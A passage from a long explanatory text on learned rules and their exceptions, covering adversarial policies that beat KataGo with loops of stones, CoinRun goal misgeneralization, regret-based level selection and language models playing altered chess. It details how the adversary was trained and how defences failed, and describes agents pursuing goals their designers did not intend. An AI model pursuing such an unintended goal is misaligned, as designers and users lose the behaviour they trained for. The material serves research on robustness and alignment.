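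No newer learning agent seems to have a published result on WaferThinMints. Bontrager and colleagues noted in 2019 that existing improvements to A2C might solve their games, and they invited researchers to try them. Without such a test, all the evidence on how trained agents handle the tenth mint comes from five agents trained with one method.

### The human player

While preparing the research for his thesis, Anderson had a human play all the games in the GVGAI competition. He writes that games could deceive the player, but the player quickly learned to get around the deception and did not repeat the mistake. Some games also contained deceptive elements that would fool a program but not a person.

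The observation comes from the games that were in the collection before Anderson made WaferThinMints and his other deceptive games, and it helped give him the idea for them. If it also holds for WaferThinMints, a person needs to die only once to learn what A2C had not mastered after five million frames. Anderson doesn't report the number of games or mistakes, or anything about the player's experience. He also writes that people can solve the deceptive games with relative ease, but again describes no test.

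The claim is plausible, since people bring experience from other games, and it would be easy to check. A researcher could ask a few dozen people who don't know the game to play it ten times each, and record how many mints they had eaten at each death. By recording the same for a learning agent, the researcher could compare how many deaths people and the agent need before they stop eating the tenth mint.

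## A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Many of the agents that failed at WaferThinMints were weak players in general, so it is hard to tell whether a bad rule or poor play overall caused their failure. Programs for the board game Go are a clearer case, because the best of them are far stronger than any human, yet they can lose to a plan that a beginner could stop. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found this plan by training a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The plan uses a loop of stones, an unusual shape that KataGo evaluates as safe when the stones are about to be captured.

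### Groups, liberties and capture

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the player removes that group from the board. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins.

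A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*. The opponent would have to fill both to capture it, but can't fill either one first, because a stone played there would have no liberties while the group still had one. A group without two eyes can survive by connecting to a safe group or by capturing some of the stones around it before its own liberties run out. The number of liberties often decides who wins such a race.

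Most groups of stones form lines and branches with loose ends, but a *cyclic group* closes into a loop, usually around enemy stones. In this diagram, X is Black, O is White, and a and b are empty points.

```
O O O O O O O
O X X X X O O
O X O a X O O
O X X X X b O
O O O O O O O
```

The ten black stones have two liberties, a and b. If the white stones outside the loop are safe, the black stones are lost, even if Black moves first. White can play b, threatening to capture the loop by playing a. Black can respond at a and capture the white stone inside, but the loop's only liberty is then the point where that stone stood. White plays there and captures all the black stones.

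### Counting the same liberties twice

Wang and colleagues report a possible explanation from David Wu, KataGo's creator. To evaluate a large group, the network has to combine information from distant parts of the board. Wu suggests that this works much like walking along the stones. On a loop, the network would fail to detect when it has returned to a point it has already covered, so it would count each liberty several times and rate the group as very safe.

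In the diagram, a walk around the loop finds two liberties. If the walk doesn't stop at its starting point, the total rises to four after the second lap and six after the third. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks, or stages of processing. If the count moved on by one stone per block, it would go around the ten stones four times and reach eight liberties. White needs two moves to capture the loop, but a group with eight liberties would seem to have plenty of time. (The speed of one stone per block is only an assumption for the example.)

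The same walk gives the right total on a line of stones with two ends because it stops at the last stone. If Wu is right, the network has learned a general rule for judging groups that works on ordinary shapes but fails on loops. Loops are rare in normal play, so training did little to push the network toward a better rule.

### How Wang and colleagues trained the adversary

KataGo's learned network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a Monte Carlo tree search uses both to look ahead. Wang and colleagues measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the search examines before each move. They estimate that the network without search plays like a weak professional, and that KataGo is superhuman above about 128 visits.

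KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained an *adversarial policy*, which is a policy trained to exploit a particular opponent. Their program, the adversary, played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the network's weights, and in the games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

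The adversary's 6-block network was much smaller than KataGo's and began with random weights. If it had played the full program from the start, it would have lost nearly every game and learned little. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a stronger version, and later to the strongest version with increasing amounts of search.

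The first adversary they trained exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well and won on the final count. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo predicted after its last move that it would win by an average of about 135 points, but it lost by about 86 on the next move.

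Wang and colleagues blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while a move could still matter. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They repeated the training against the patched program to produce the adversary that uses loops. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary began to rely mainly on loops fairly late in its training. About 40% of the way through, it was already winning by luring KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, though this was more often an ordinary group than a loop. KataGo would fill one of the group's last two liberties to connect some stones, and the adversary would capture the whole group. This worked against the network alone, but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Near the end of training, the adversary learned to set traps that take more moves to spring.

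In one typical game, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary gave up most of the board but placed a small, seemingly dead group in one corner area. KataGo surrounded this group with a loop of stones, and the adversary then surrounded the loop from outside over more than 100 moves. KataGo could have saved its stones with a simple move at any time until move 189. In most of the adversary's wins, KataGo was more than 99% confident of winning for most of the game and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

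### How much search helps

The table shows how the finished adversary did against the unpatched network of 2022.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Search makes KataGo harder to beat, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware. The last two figures are rough, since 36 wins in 50 games is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

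A search relies on the network to evaluate the positions where it stops. If the capture lies beyond those positions, searching more only adds wrong evaluations of the same loop. Wang and colleagues examined the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won. The capture came an average of about 6.4 moves later against a weaker opponent with less search, and about 8.4 moves later against KataGo with 10 million visits. The adversary seems to have learned to set up the capture further in advance.

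The researchers also gave KataGo extra search in ten positions from games against an earlier version of the adversary, where it had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games where the final version had beaten KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

### A champion's conqueror that loses to beginners

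The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. A public version played more than 2,300 games on KGS, an online Go server, and earned a rating of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The adversary beats KataGo, but KataGo would easily beat the people who beat the adversary. This is good evidence that the adversary exploits a specific weakness and has not found a better way to play.

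People can copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on KGS, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. He placed a small group for the bot to surround, encircled the loop of stones this created, and made its capture certain before the bot defended. He also had to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

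Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and the adversary was still planning for KataGo's replies. People had more success playing the attack themselves. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, and others have used loops against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The attack therefore doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves or on a flaw unique to one network.

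### How far the explanation holds

The evidence that loops cause the misjudgement is strong. Wang and colleagues made pairs of boards that differed by one or two stones, so that the loop was complete on one board and broken on the other. The change barely affected the score and left the groups' liberties, their safety and the best moves the same. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards in some pairs very differently. These pairs serve as the matched games that a designed trap needs, because the exception, a complete loop, is almost the only difference between the two boards.

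The researchers also compared the network's internal activity on paired boards. At layer 26, two or three *channels*, which each hold one number for every point on the board, differed across the whole board. The same channels changed when KataGo's developer trained the network on loops. As a check, they moved a stone on a board where the loop was already broken, and the channels showed no unusual difference. The researchers warn that layer 26 may only show an effect of the error, and that the cause may be in earlier layers.

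Repeated counting is still a conjecture, because none of these tests measured the network's estimate of how many liberties a loop has. A different rule could produce the same mistake. A group that encloses part of the board usually has room for eyes, so a network might rate a loop as safe because it surrounds something, however many liberties it has.

Two facts also don't fit the counting explanation well. First, KataGo doesn't have to work out liberties entirely by itself, because a hand-written routine adds liberty counts to its input. The network could still overcount if the routine distinguishes only small numbers, or if the network combines several groups into one estimate, but the explanation then depends on one of these extra assumptions. Second, KataGo seems to misjudge some loops with one stone missing. A count that moves along connected stones would stop at the gap, unless the network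 treats stones that could soon connect as already connected.

A researcher could test the idea by training a probe to read the network's estimate of the number of liberties. If the network goes around the loop for a fixed number of steps, it should overcount more on short loops than on long ones with the same number of liberties. A published test of this kind is hard to find.

Later work did test a related idea, that the weakness comes from the type of network. KataGo uses a *convolutional network*, in which most stages combine information only from neighbouring points, so information about a long group spreads step by step. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can combine information from distant points directly. On their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, they rate this program just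 short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

The transformer had the same blind spot. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. But an adversary that the team retrained against the transformer won 78% of games, even though the transformer used 65,536 visits. So the failure doesn't require a convolutional network. This is evidence against the view that a network fails on loops because it can pass information only between neighbours. Wu's idea could still be right, since a transformer could also learn to count step by step.

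In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Tseng and colleagues describe a network that mixes the two designs. They report that it handles loops better than a convolutional network of similar size but remains vulnerable.

All these programs learned mainly from self-play, which Tseng and colleagues consider a likely remaining cause. When a program plays a copy of itself, both sides wrongly evaluate loops as safe, and neither tries to surround one. The mistake rarely leads to a loss, so training does little to correct it.

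### Other failures and how KataGo's developer fixed them

Wang and colleagues list several other blind spots in Go programs, drawing largely on discussion with Wu. One is the *ladder*, in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group, the other keeps extending it, and the stones zigzag across the board. Each player has only one sensible move at each step, so whether the group escapes depends on what the ladder runs into, often dozens of moves later. Beginners learn to follow the diagonal and check. Programs get ladders wrong even with thousands of visits, especially early in the game. Wu solved the problem in KataGo by adding a separate routine that works out ladders and includes the results in the network's input.

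Programs also occasionally fail to detect that a player can capture a very large group on the next move, so KataGo's input includes liberty counts. In both cases, an exact calculation replaces a judgement that the network makes unreliably. In WaferThinMints, the equivalent would be to give the agent the number of mints it has eaten instead of a picture of the green bar. This approach works well, but only if someone already knows what the network gets wrong and can write a procedure to calculate it.

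A few complicated openings contain strange moves that a player must find to avoid falling behind. Wu added a large collection of these sequences to the training instead of writing a routine for them. Other programs still misplay some of them. Another old trick, mirroring the opponent's moves, usually needs no special fix, because a program usually finds, by chance, a good move that breaks the symmetry.

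A repair can create a new exception. The ban on early passing forced KataGo to keep playing as long as it had a move outside its secure territory. This rule is sensible unless the board contains a *seki*, a standoff in which whoever plays first loses stones. In one example, the unpatched program passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched program has to play, so it loses its stones and then loses the game by 25.5 points. Wang and colleagues discovered this when another adversary they were training began to set up such standoffs.

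### Training KataGo against loops

Wu had no exact routine for judging loops, so he trained KataGo on them. From December 2022, about 0.08% of its practice games began from positions in which an attack with a loop was already under way. He chose the positions by hand and added pairs of similar groups with different numbers of liberties or eyes, so that the network would have to tell them apart.

This worked against the original adversary. By May 2023, that adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against the network without search, and none of 400 when KataGo searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved network, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still used loops but built them at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

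Tseng and colleagues continued this contest with later versions of KataGo. They also tried a more intensive defence on the 2022 network. They trained it against an adversary, trained the adversary to beat the updated network, and repeated this for nine rounds. About 18% of the network's practice games were against the adversary. The table shows how each network did against the loop-building adversary trained to beat it.

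| KataGo network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before training on loops | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |

The figures depend on how good an attack the researchers happened to find as well as on how well KataGo defends, so the rise from 2023 to 2024 doesn't mean that KataGo's defence got worse. Wang and colleagues stopped training their 2023 adversary because of a conference deadline. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, up from its predecessor's 27%.

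Each defence worked mainly against known attacks. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the adversaries that had beaten the December 2023 network. By May, the best of these adversaries won only 3% of games at 4,096 visits, down from 65%. But the next adversary used a bigger, more oblong loop and won 75%. To a human, these variants are practically the same. In each, the player only has to capture the weak stones inside the loop before the opponent captures the loop itself, which Tseng and colleagues call trivial.

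From this they conclude that the programs do not represent the loop as a feature, although amateurs learn it easily. But the measurements at layer 26 show that something in the network responds when a loop closes, so the network may detect loops without having learned what they mean for a group's safety. Either way, training on one kind of loop didn't teach KataGo a rule that covered the others.

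One adversary, trained against the December 2023 network, beat KataGo without using a loop. It got KataGo to give up two stones needlessly. KataGo then needed to capture one stone back, but a rule of Go forbids any move that repeats an earlier position of the whole board, and in these games that rule blocked the recapture. The adversary used the delay to revive a dead group. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched more. The mistake is puzzling, because KataGo's input marks the forbidden moves, and Tseng and colleagues say that giving up the stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

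In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues see this as a reason for hope, since faster ways of finding attacks would let a developer train against many more of them. The defence training may also have weakened the network in ordinary games. At 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network beat the nine-round network 66% of the time. Tseng and colleagues had expected some loss of strength, but they had also switched off several features of KataGo's normal training, so practice against the adversary may not explain all of it.

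### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

These results describe networks that are now more than two years old. KataGo's developer and volunteers have continued to train it, and its training site lists a large new network from April 2026 that became the strongest with a reliable rating. The site calculates ratings from games between KataGo networks, so a higher rating is weak evidence that a network handles loops better, because opponents that share the blind spot are unlikely to exploit it. The 2022 network had the blind spot even though its rating was the highest reliable one at the time.

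Some recent changes to KataGo could matter for blind spots. *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the release notes for version 1.16.5, announces experimental support for training transformers, though the engine could not yet run them. The experiment of Tseng and colleagues suggests that a transformer alone would not remove the problem. An optional feature from October 2025 helps people who use KataGo to analyse games, but only after they have led the program to the blind spot. If the user follows a line of play until KataGo finds a good move it had missed, KataGo can take that move into account when the user goes back to an earlier position.

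The most recent network in the published win rates above is from May 2024. To find out whether the 2026 networks are safe, a tester would have to train a new adversary against them, because each earlier network had already learned to resist the old adversaries.

### An exception nobody planned

Anderson built WaferThinMints around its deadly tenth mint, but nobody designed Go to punish programs that misjudge loops. Go's rules treat a loop like any other group. Loops are an exception only to what KataGo has learned, so a player who judges them correctly would see nothing special about them.

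Whether a general rule is worth relying on depends partly on how often its exception comes up, but here the opponent controls that frequency. Suppose that a misjudged loop decides one ordinary game in 10,000. The mistake then lowers KataGo's win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice in its results. Against an opponent that builds a loop in every game, the same mistake can make KataGo lose nearly all of them. The risk therefore can't be estimated from ordinary games.

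MADRID, the program that searched for weaknesses in a football-playing agent, could place the ball and the players anywhere, but the Go adversary has to reach its position through legal moves, against an opponent that could prevent the loop at many points. It succeeds because KataGo evaluates each move towards the loop favourably and so doesn't prevent it. The adversary's sacrifices elsewhere also raise KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning.

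A detail of the adversary's training bears on Anderson and colleagues' claim that better agents can be easier to deceive. When the adversary was winning by exploiting large groups short of liberties, it did well against strong KataGo networks without search, but its results against a very early, weak one got worse. Wang and colleagues looked at the games and suspect that the weak network was no better at recognizing the danger. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happened to save the group. The stronger networks had learned not to waste moves on groups that seemed safe.

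The early-passing trick let an opponent that placed its stones at random win every game against a moderately strong older network without search, but fewer than half of its games against the stronger 2022 network.

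## What agents learn when training holds few exceptions or none

KataGo seldom met loops in training. Researchers can create such a gap on purpose by keeping every exception out of the training levels and adding them only in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this with CoinRun, a small platform game about collecting a coin. Their trained agents crossed the test levels skilfully but usually ran straight past the coin.

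### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun as a game that existing training methods could master. The player starts at the far left of a level, and the coin lies at the far right. Fixed obstacles and moving enemies stand between them, and touching either kills the player. The player is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A level ends when the player collects the coin, dies, or reaches 1,000 steps.

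Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always beside the wall at the right-hand end. Their training method, proximal policy optimization, is like A2C in using an *actor* that chooses the moves and a *critic* that estimates future reward. The network received only the current picture and had no memory. In the test levels, the coin was at a random spot the player could reach.

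Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so most of the coins the trained agent collected were probably just in its way. In one level, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lies behind it.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent's small advantage comes from dodging enemies. The coin may also have attracted it slightly. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, and their agents missed the visible one somewhat less often. The two papers score the agents differently, so their rates can't be compared directly.

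### What a few moved coins change

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin at a random spot in some of the training levels. Moving it in 2,000 of the 100,000 levels (2%) greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels reduced it further.

The coin's position doesn't have to vary much in training for agents to learn to find it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the training coins were spread evenly over the last fifth of each level. Agents trained this way could find coins anywhere in the test levels.

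Results were less encouraging in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to steer a mouse to cheese that was always in the top right corner. In the test, the agents went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, and gradually enlarged that region. The agents improved, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

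The difference may be due to how much the habit reduces the agent's reward. A mouse that heads for the corner and then looks around still finds nearby cheese after a short delay, so training does little to discourage the habit. A CoinRun player that runs past the coin gets no reward unless it turns back.

### Keys and chests

In another game from the same experiments, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests brings a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test levels the ratio was reversed and half the keys were useless.

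The agents made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. This wasted time and lowered their score, because later rewards counted for less. Some spent the rest of the level trying to reach the picture of the keys they already held, which the game shows in the top right corner.

The rule "collect keys" resembles "eat mints" more than "go right" does. Both objects are valuable up to a limit, which depends on the number of chests for keys and on the room left in the player's stomach for mints. But a surplus key only wastes time, whereas the tenth mint loses the player 20 points. The rule about keys was also a reasonable one to learn, since keys were the scarce item in training and an agent finds them more often than it opens chests.

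### Two rules with the same reward

An agent in WaferThinMints can learn from its mistakes, because it loses 20 points for eating a tenth mint. In the original CoinRun training, by contrast, an agent that runs to the end and an agent that looks for the coin both score 10 points on every level they complete. Longer training can't favor either behavior, because no level rewards one more than the other.

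"Go right" is the wrong lesson only because of what the designer intended. If the designer had wanted an agent that finishes levels and had used the coin to mark the end, the same agent would have learned the right lesson, and an agent that turned back for a misplaced coin would be the failure. The game's code still gives the reward for the coin in the test levels, but the agents had finished learning by then and had never seen a level where the difference between getting the coin and reaching the end mattered.

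In a second maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had followed the colour. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow objects.

Other agents prefer shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one of twelve coloured shapes in a maze, then tested which objects they chose in new mazes. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. Both teams used networks that learn from pictures of mazes, so the method alone doesn't determine which of two equally rewarded features an agent will follow.

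### A wrong goal or a wrong rule?

Langosco and colleagues call these failures *goal misgeneralization*. In a new environment, an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what the designer intended. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous because a skilled agent can do more damage.

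The CoinRun agent's behaviour can also be described without a goal, as moving right and jumping over whatever is in the way. The two descriptions lead to different predictions when the only path to the end requires a detour to the left. An agent with the goal of reaching the end should take the detour, while an agent with a rule about moving right should get stuck.

Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to decide. They compare how well two kinds of explanation account for the path an agent takes:

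P(path | some goal) = the sum over goals R of P(path | R) × P(R)

P(path | some rule) = the sum over rules d of P(path | d) × P(d)

If the first number is larger and the agent scores badly in the test, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. In a trial on a 20-by-20 grid, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that the agent was pursuing a goal when its paths led to the goal's old position. The probability was 6.7% for paths that wandered randomly until they hit a memorised route.

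This supports the definition but doesn't settle the case of CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues constructed the paths themselves to imitate the different failures, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games. The rules in the comparison were also very simple and could respond only to the type of square directly ahead. A rule that also used the agent's position, such as "go up to the top row, then right", would produce much the same paths as a goal in the corner. But adding such rules wouldn't necessarily reverse the result, because a wider range of rules gives each one a smaller prior probability.

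Another experiment makes it hard to attribute a single goal to the CoinRun agent. The critic gave high values to pictures of the end of the level, whether or not they contained a coin. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by it should have stopped there. But all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "the wall is good", and neither had learned about the coin.

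Brown and Young's results are a better fit for describing agents as having goals. They tested 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some objects with colours and shapes that the agents had never seen. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairs to fit a score for every object. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, although nothing in training required this. A rule such as "approach whatever looks most like a red cross" would also produce a consistent ranking, so the result doesn't rule out the simpler description that the agents follow such a rule.

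Researchers don't always distinguish strictly between goal misgeneralization and loss of capability. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents an agent whose policy is a decision tree, which a person can read directly. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The thesis calls this goal misgeneralization, but by Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent that gets stuck has lost its capability.

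For CoinRun, "a rule about moving right" is the safer description of what the agent learned, because it assumes less and fits the experiment with the permeable wall. Testing the agent on a level that requires a detour to the left would do more to settle the question than further argument. Which description is correct matters less for preventing the failure, since both imply the same gap in training.

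### Choosing levels by regret

If exceptions are rare, a designer can try to find them and train on them more often. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested a way to do this without knowing in advance which levels are exceptions. It chooses levels by *regret*, the same kind of measure that MADRID uses to find a finished agent's weaknesses. For a policy π on a level θ (theta),

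regret(π, θ) = V(best policy, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the average total reward, with later rewards counting less.

Suppose a mouse always goes to the corner, where the cheese usually is. Its regret on ordinary levels is zero. On an exception, with the cheese elsewhere, the best policy might score 0.9 and the mouse 0.1, for a regret of 0.8. If one level in 1,000 is an exception, the mouse's average regret is only 0.0008, so ordinary training does little to change its policy. *Minimax regret* training instead aims to minimize the policy's worst-case regret. For this mouse, the worst case is 0.8, which occurs when every level is an exception.

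Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a result about each approach. Scores run from 0 to 1, and training ends with a policy whose score is within ε (epsilon) of the best possible.

- If the share of exceptions in ordinary training is no larger than ε, a policy that follows the wrong goal on every level can still pass as good enough. Training may not produce this policy, but nothing excludes it.
- If training comes within ε of the smallest possible worst regret, the policy scores within ε of the best on any mix of levels, including one made up only of exceptions.

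The second result has demanding conditions. The set of possible levels must include the exceptions, the reward must be correct in them, and the agent must be able to observe which level it is in. If it can't, the guarantee weakens, because even the best policy may incur some regret. An agent in WaferThinMints that cannot see the green bar is in a similar position.

In practice, a program can only approximate the worst case. Researchers call this approach *unsupervised environment design*, because the program decides which levels the agent practises on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two versions. The simpler one, prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels and repeatedly does one of two things:

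1. Generate a batch of new levels, let the agent play them without learning from them, and estimate its regret on each. Keep those with the highest regret.
2. Take levels from the store, with a preference for high regret, train the agent on them, and update the estimates.

After each round of training, the more advanced version, ACCEL, makes small random changes to the levels it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. It then estimates the regret on the altered copies and keeps those with high regret. This way, ACCEL can produce many useful exceptions from a single one in the store.

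Calculating regret also requires the best possible score on a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried calculating that score exactly, which is possible in small mazes, and estimating it as the highest score the agent had ever achieved on the level, which can be done in any game.

### Results with rare exceptions

Tests of the methods used three maze games. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In another, it is usually on a dish, and an agent can learn to look for the dish instead of the cheese. The third is a version of keys and chests in which ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and exceptions have 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of exceptions in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

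The table sets their results beside those for CoinRun. "Ordinary training" means drawing levels at random with a fixed share of exceptions.

| Game | Exceptions needed in ordinary training | ACCEL with exact best scores |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 2% helped greatly | Not tested |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Worked at 0.001% |
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Worked at 0.001% |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | Worked at 0.001% |

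When exceptions made up less of the training than these shares, the agents given ordinary training still did well on ordinary levels. On the exceptions, they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

The published settings for the two cheese games imply that an agent played about 1.6 million levels in ordinary training, if each of the 256 parallel games received a new level in every round. About 16,000 of those levels, or 1%, would have been exceptions, yet the agent in the corner game still learned the wrong lesson. ACCEL would also have generated about 1.6 million new levels, but at a share of 0.001%, only about 16 of them would have been exceptions. ACCEL's changes left the cheese where it was, so the agent in the corner game must have learned to look for cheese from a handful of positions in many different mazes.

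Longer ordinary training is a poor substitute for regret-based training. In the game with the dish, agents that met exceptions in 0.1% of levels gradually stopped making the mistake after 200 million steps. When exceptions were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training didn't bring agents to the level that most of the regret-based methods reached within 200 million. Regret-based training took about twice as long per run, because the agent also had to play levels just to have them assessed, but ordinary training was given far more extra time than that.

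The estimate of the best score is the method's weak point. With the general estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. An exception in this game has only three chests, so an agent rarely gets a high score there by luck. Suppose the best policy would score 3 points on a level, but the agent usually scores 1 and has never scored more. Its true regret is 2, but the program estimates it as 0 and discards the level. The estimate is therefore least reliable on levels where the agent has never done the right thing, and those are the levels it most needs to practice.

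Choosing levels by low scores alone works badly, although it avoids having to estimate the best score. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the corner game, levels where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese usually made up about 80% of the stored levels. The agents didn't even learn to play ordinary levels. Choosing levels by regret screens out such hopeless cases, as it does in MADRID.

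Samvelyan extended regret-based training to two-player games with MAESTRO, a method that chooses the opponent and the level together. This matters when an exception depends on both, because the hardest level and the hardest opponent, chosen separately, may not make the hardest combination.

### When training has no exceptions at all

Replaying levels by regret can't help if none of them is an exception. With a 0% share of exceptions, ACCEL failed in its standard form, which changes walls, but succeeded when its random changes could also move the cheese or alter the numbers of keys and chests. The designer still had to know that these features could vary.

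Armstrong and colleagues instead let their agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without rewards, after normal CoinRun training. Their program compared pictures from these levels with the earlier ones and produced two possible explanations of the original reward: the agent had been rewarded for reaching the right-hand end or for getting the coin. A person looked at an example of each and chose the coin. After 100,000 further steps of training on that answer, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, up from 59.13%. Without the person's choice, an agent that pursued both possible goals got it in 65.42%.

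One answer from a person therefore helped, though the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The result is hard to check because the program is a proprietary product of the company behind the paper, and the paper tests it on only one game. The method also requires examples of the new kind of level before the agent is put to use.

### How many exceptions are enough

The share of exceptions that training needs varies by game. Ordinary training needed about 1% in one maze game and about 10% in two others, and 2% made a large difference in CoinRun. A designer who can't test for the threshold should probably aim for at least 10%, or use a method that repeats the exceptions it finds. Under the best conditions, with exact regret and changes that produced more exceptions from each one found, about one exception in 100,000 levels was enough.

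The timing of exceptions may also matter. Brown and Young trained many of their agents in two stages, each with a different target object. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that no longer brought a reward. When the two targets shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. An agent that has already learned "go right" might similarly be slow to notice the coin if exceptions appear only late in training, since going right still explains most of its rewards. Brown and Young did not vary the share of exceptions, so this is a guess.

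All the thresholds come from tests with the same kind of exceptions as in training. A mouse that had seen cheese away from the corner had to find cheese in other places away from the corner. Even then, particular agents failed in some positions. Training KataGo on some loops did not protect it against slightly different ones, which suggests that a high share of one kind of exception in training may do little to prevent failures on another.

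Another difference from the tenth mint is that a misplaced coin is there from the start of the level, so a program can select that level for practice, whereas the mint becomes dangerous only during play. A designer could get around this by also training the agent from the starting position suggested earlier for testing, with a full bar and a mint on the next square. Eating the mint would lose 20 points and walking away would lose none, so an agent that ate it would have a regret of 20. The program would keep returning to that position until the agent stopped eating the mint.

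## Language models that carry rules into unfamiliar games

The agents in the CoinRun and maze experiments learned their rules by playing the same game they later failed at. A *language model*, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, can learn rules for a game it has never played. Its training text includes chess books, records of matches and descriptions of arcade games, so it starts a new game with expectations about what the pieces do and how to win.

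The exception can then be the new game itself. In WaferThinMints, nine safe mints come before the deadly one, so the usual rule works at first. In nearly every chess text, White starts with a knight on g1, but if a model relies on that rule in a game where someone has set the pieces up differently, it is wrong from the start.

A tester can write the new rules into the model's prompt, the text it receives before it answers. If the model still follows the old rule, it didn't use the cue it was given. Without instructions, the model has to discover the rules by playing.

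### Chess with a different starting position

In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested language models on a version of chess in which knights and bishops swap places at the start. The models had to classify short openings as legal or illegal. GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time, did well with the ordinary starting position and much worse with the altered one.

In ordinary chess, White often begins by moving the knight from g1 to f3. After the swap, the piece on g1 is a bishop, which can't reach f3 because it moves only diagonally. A model that still applies the ordinary set-up will classify the move as legal.

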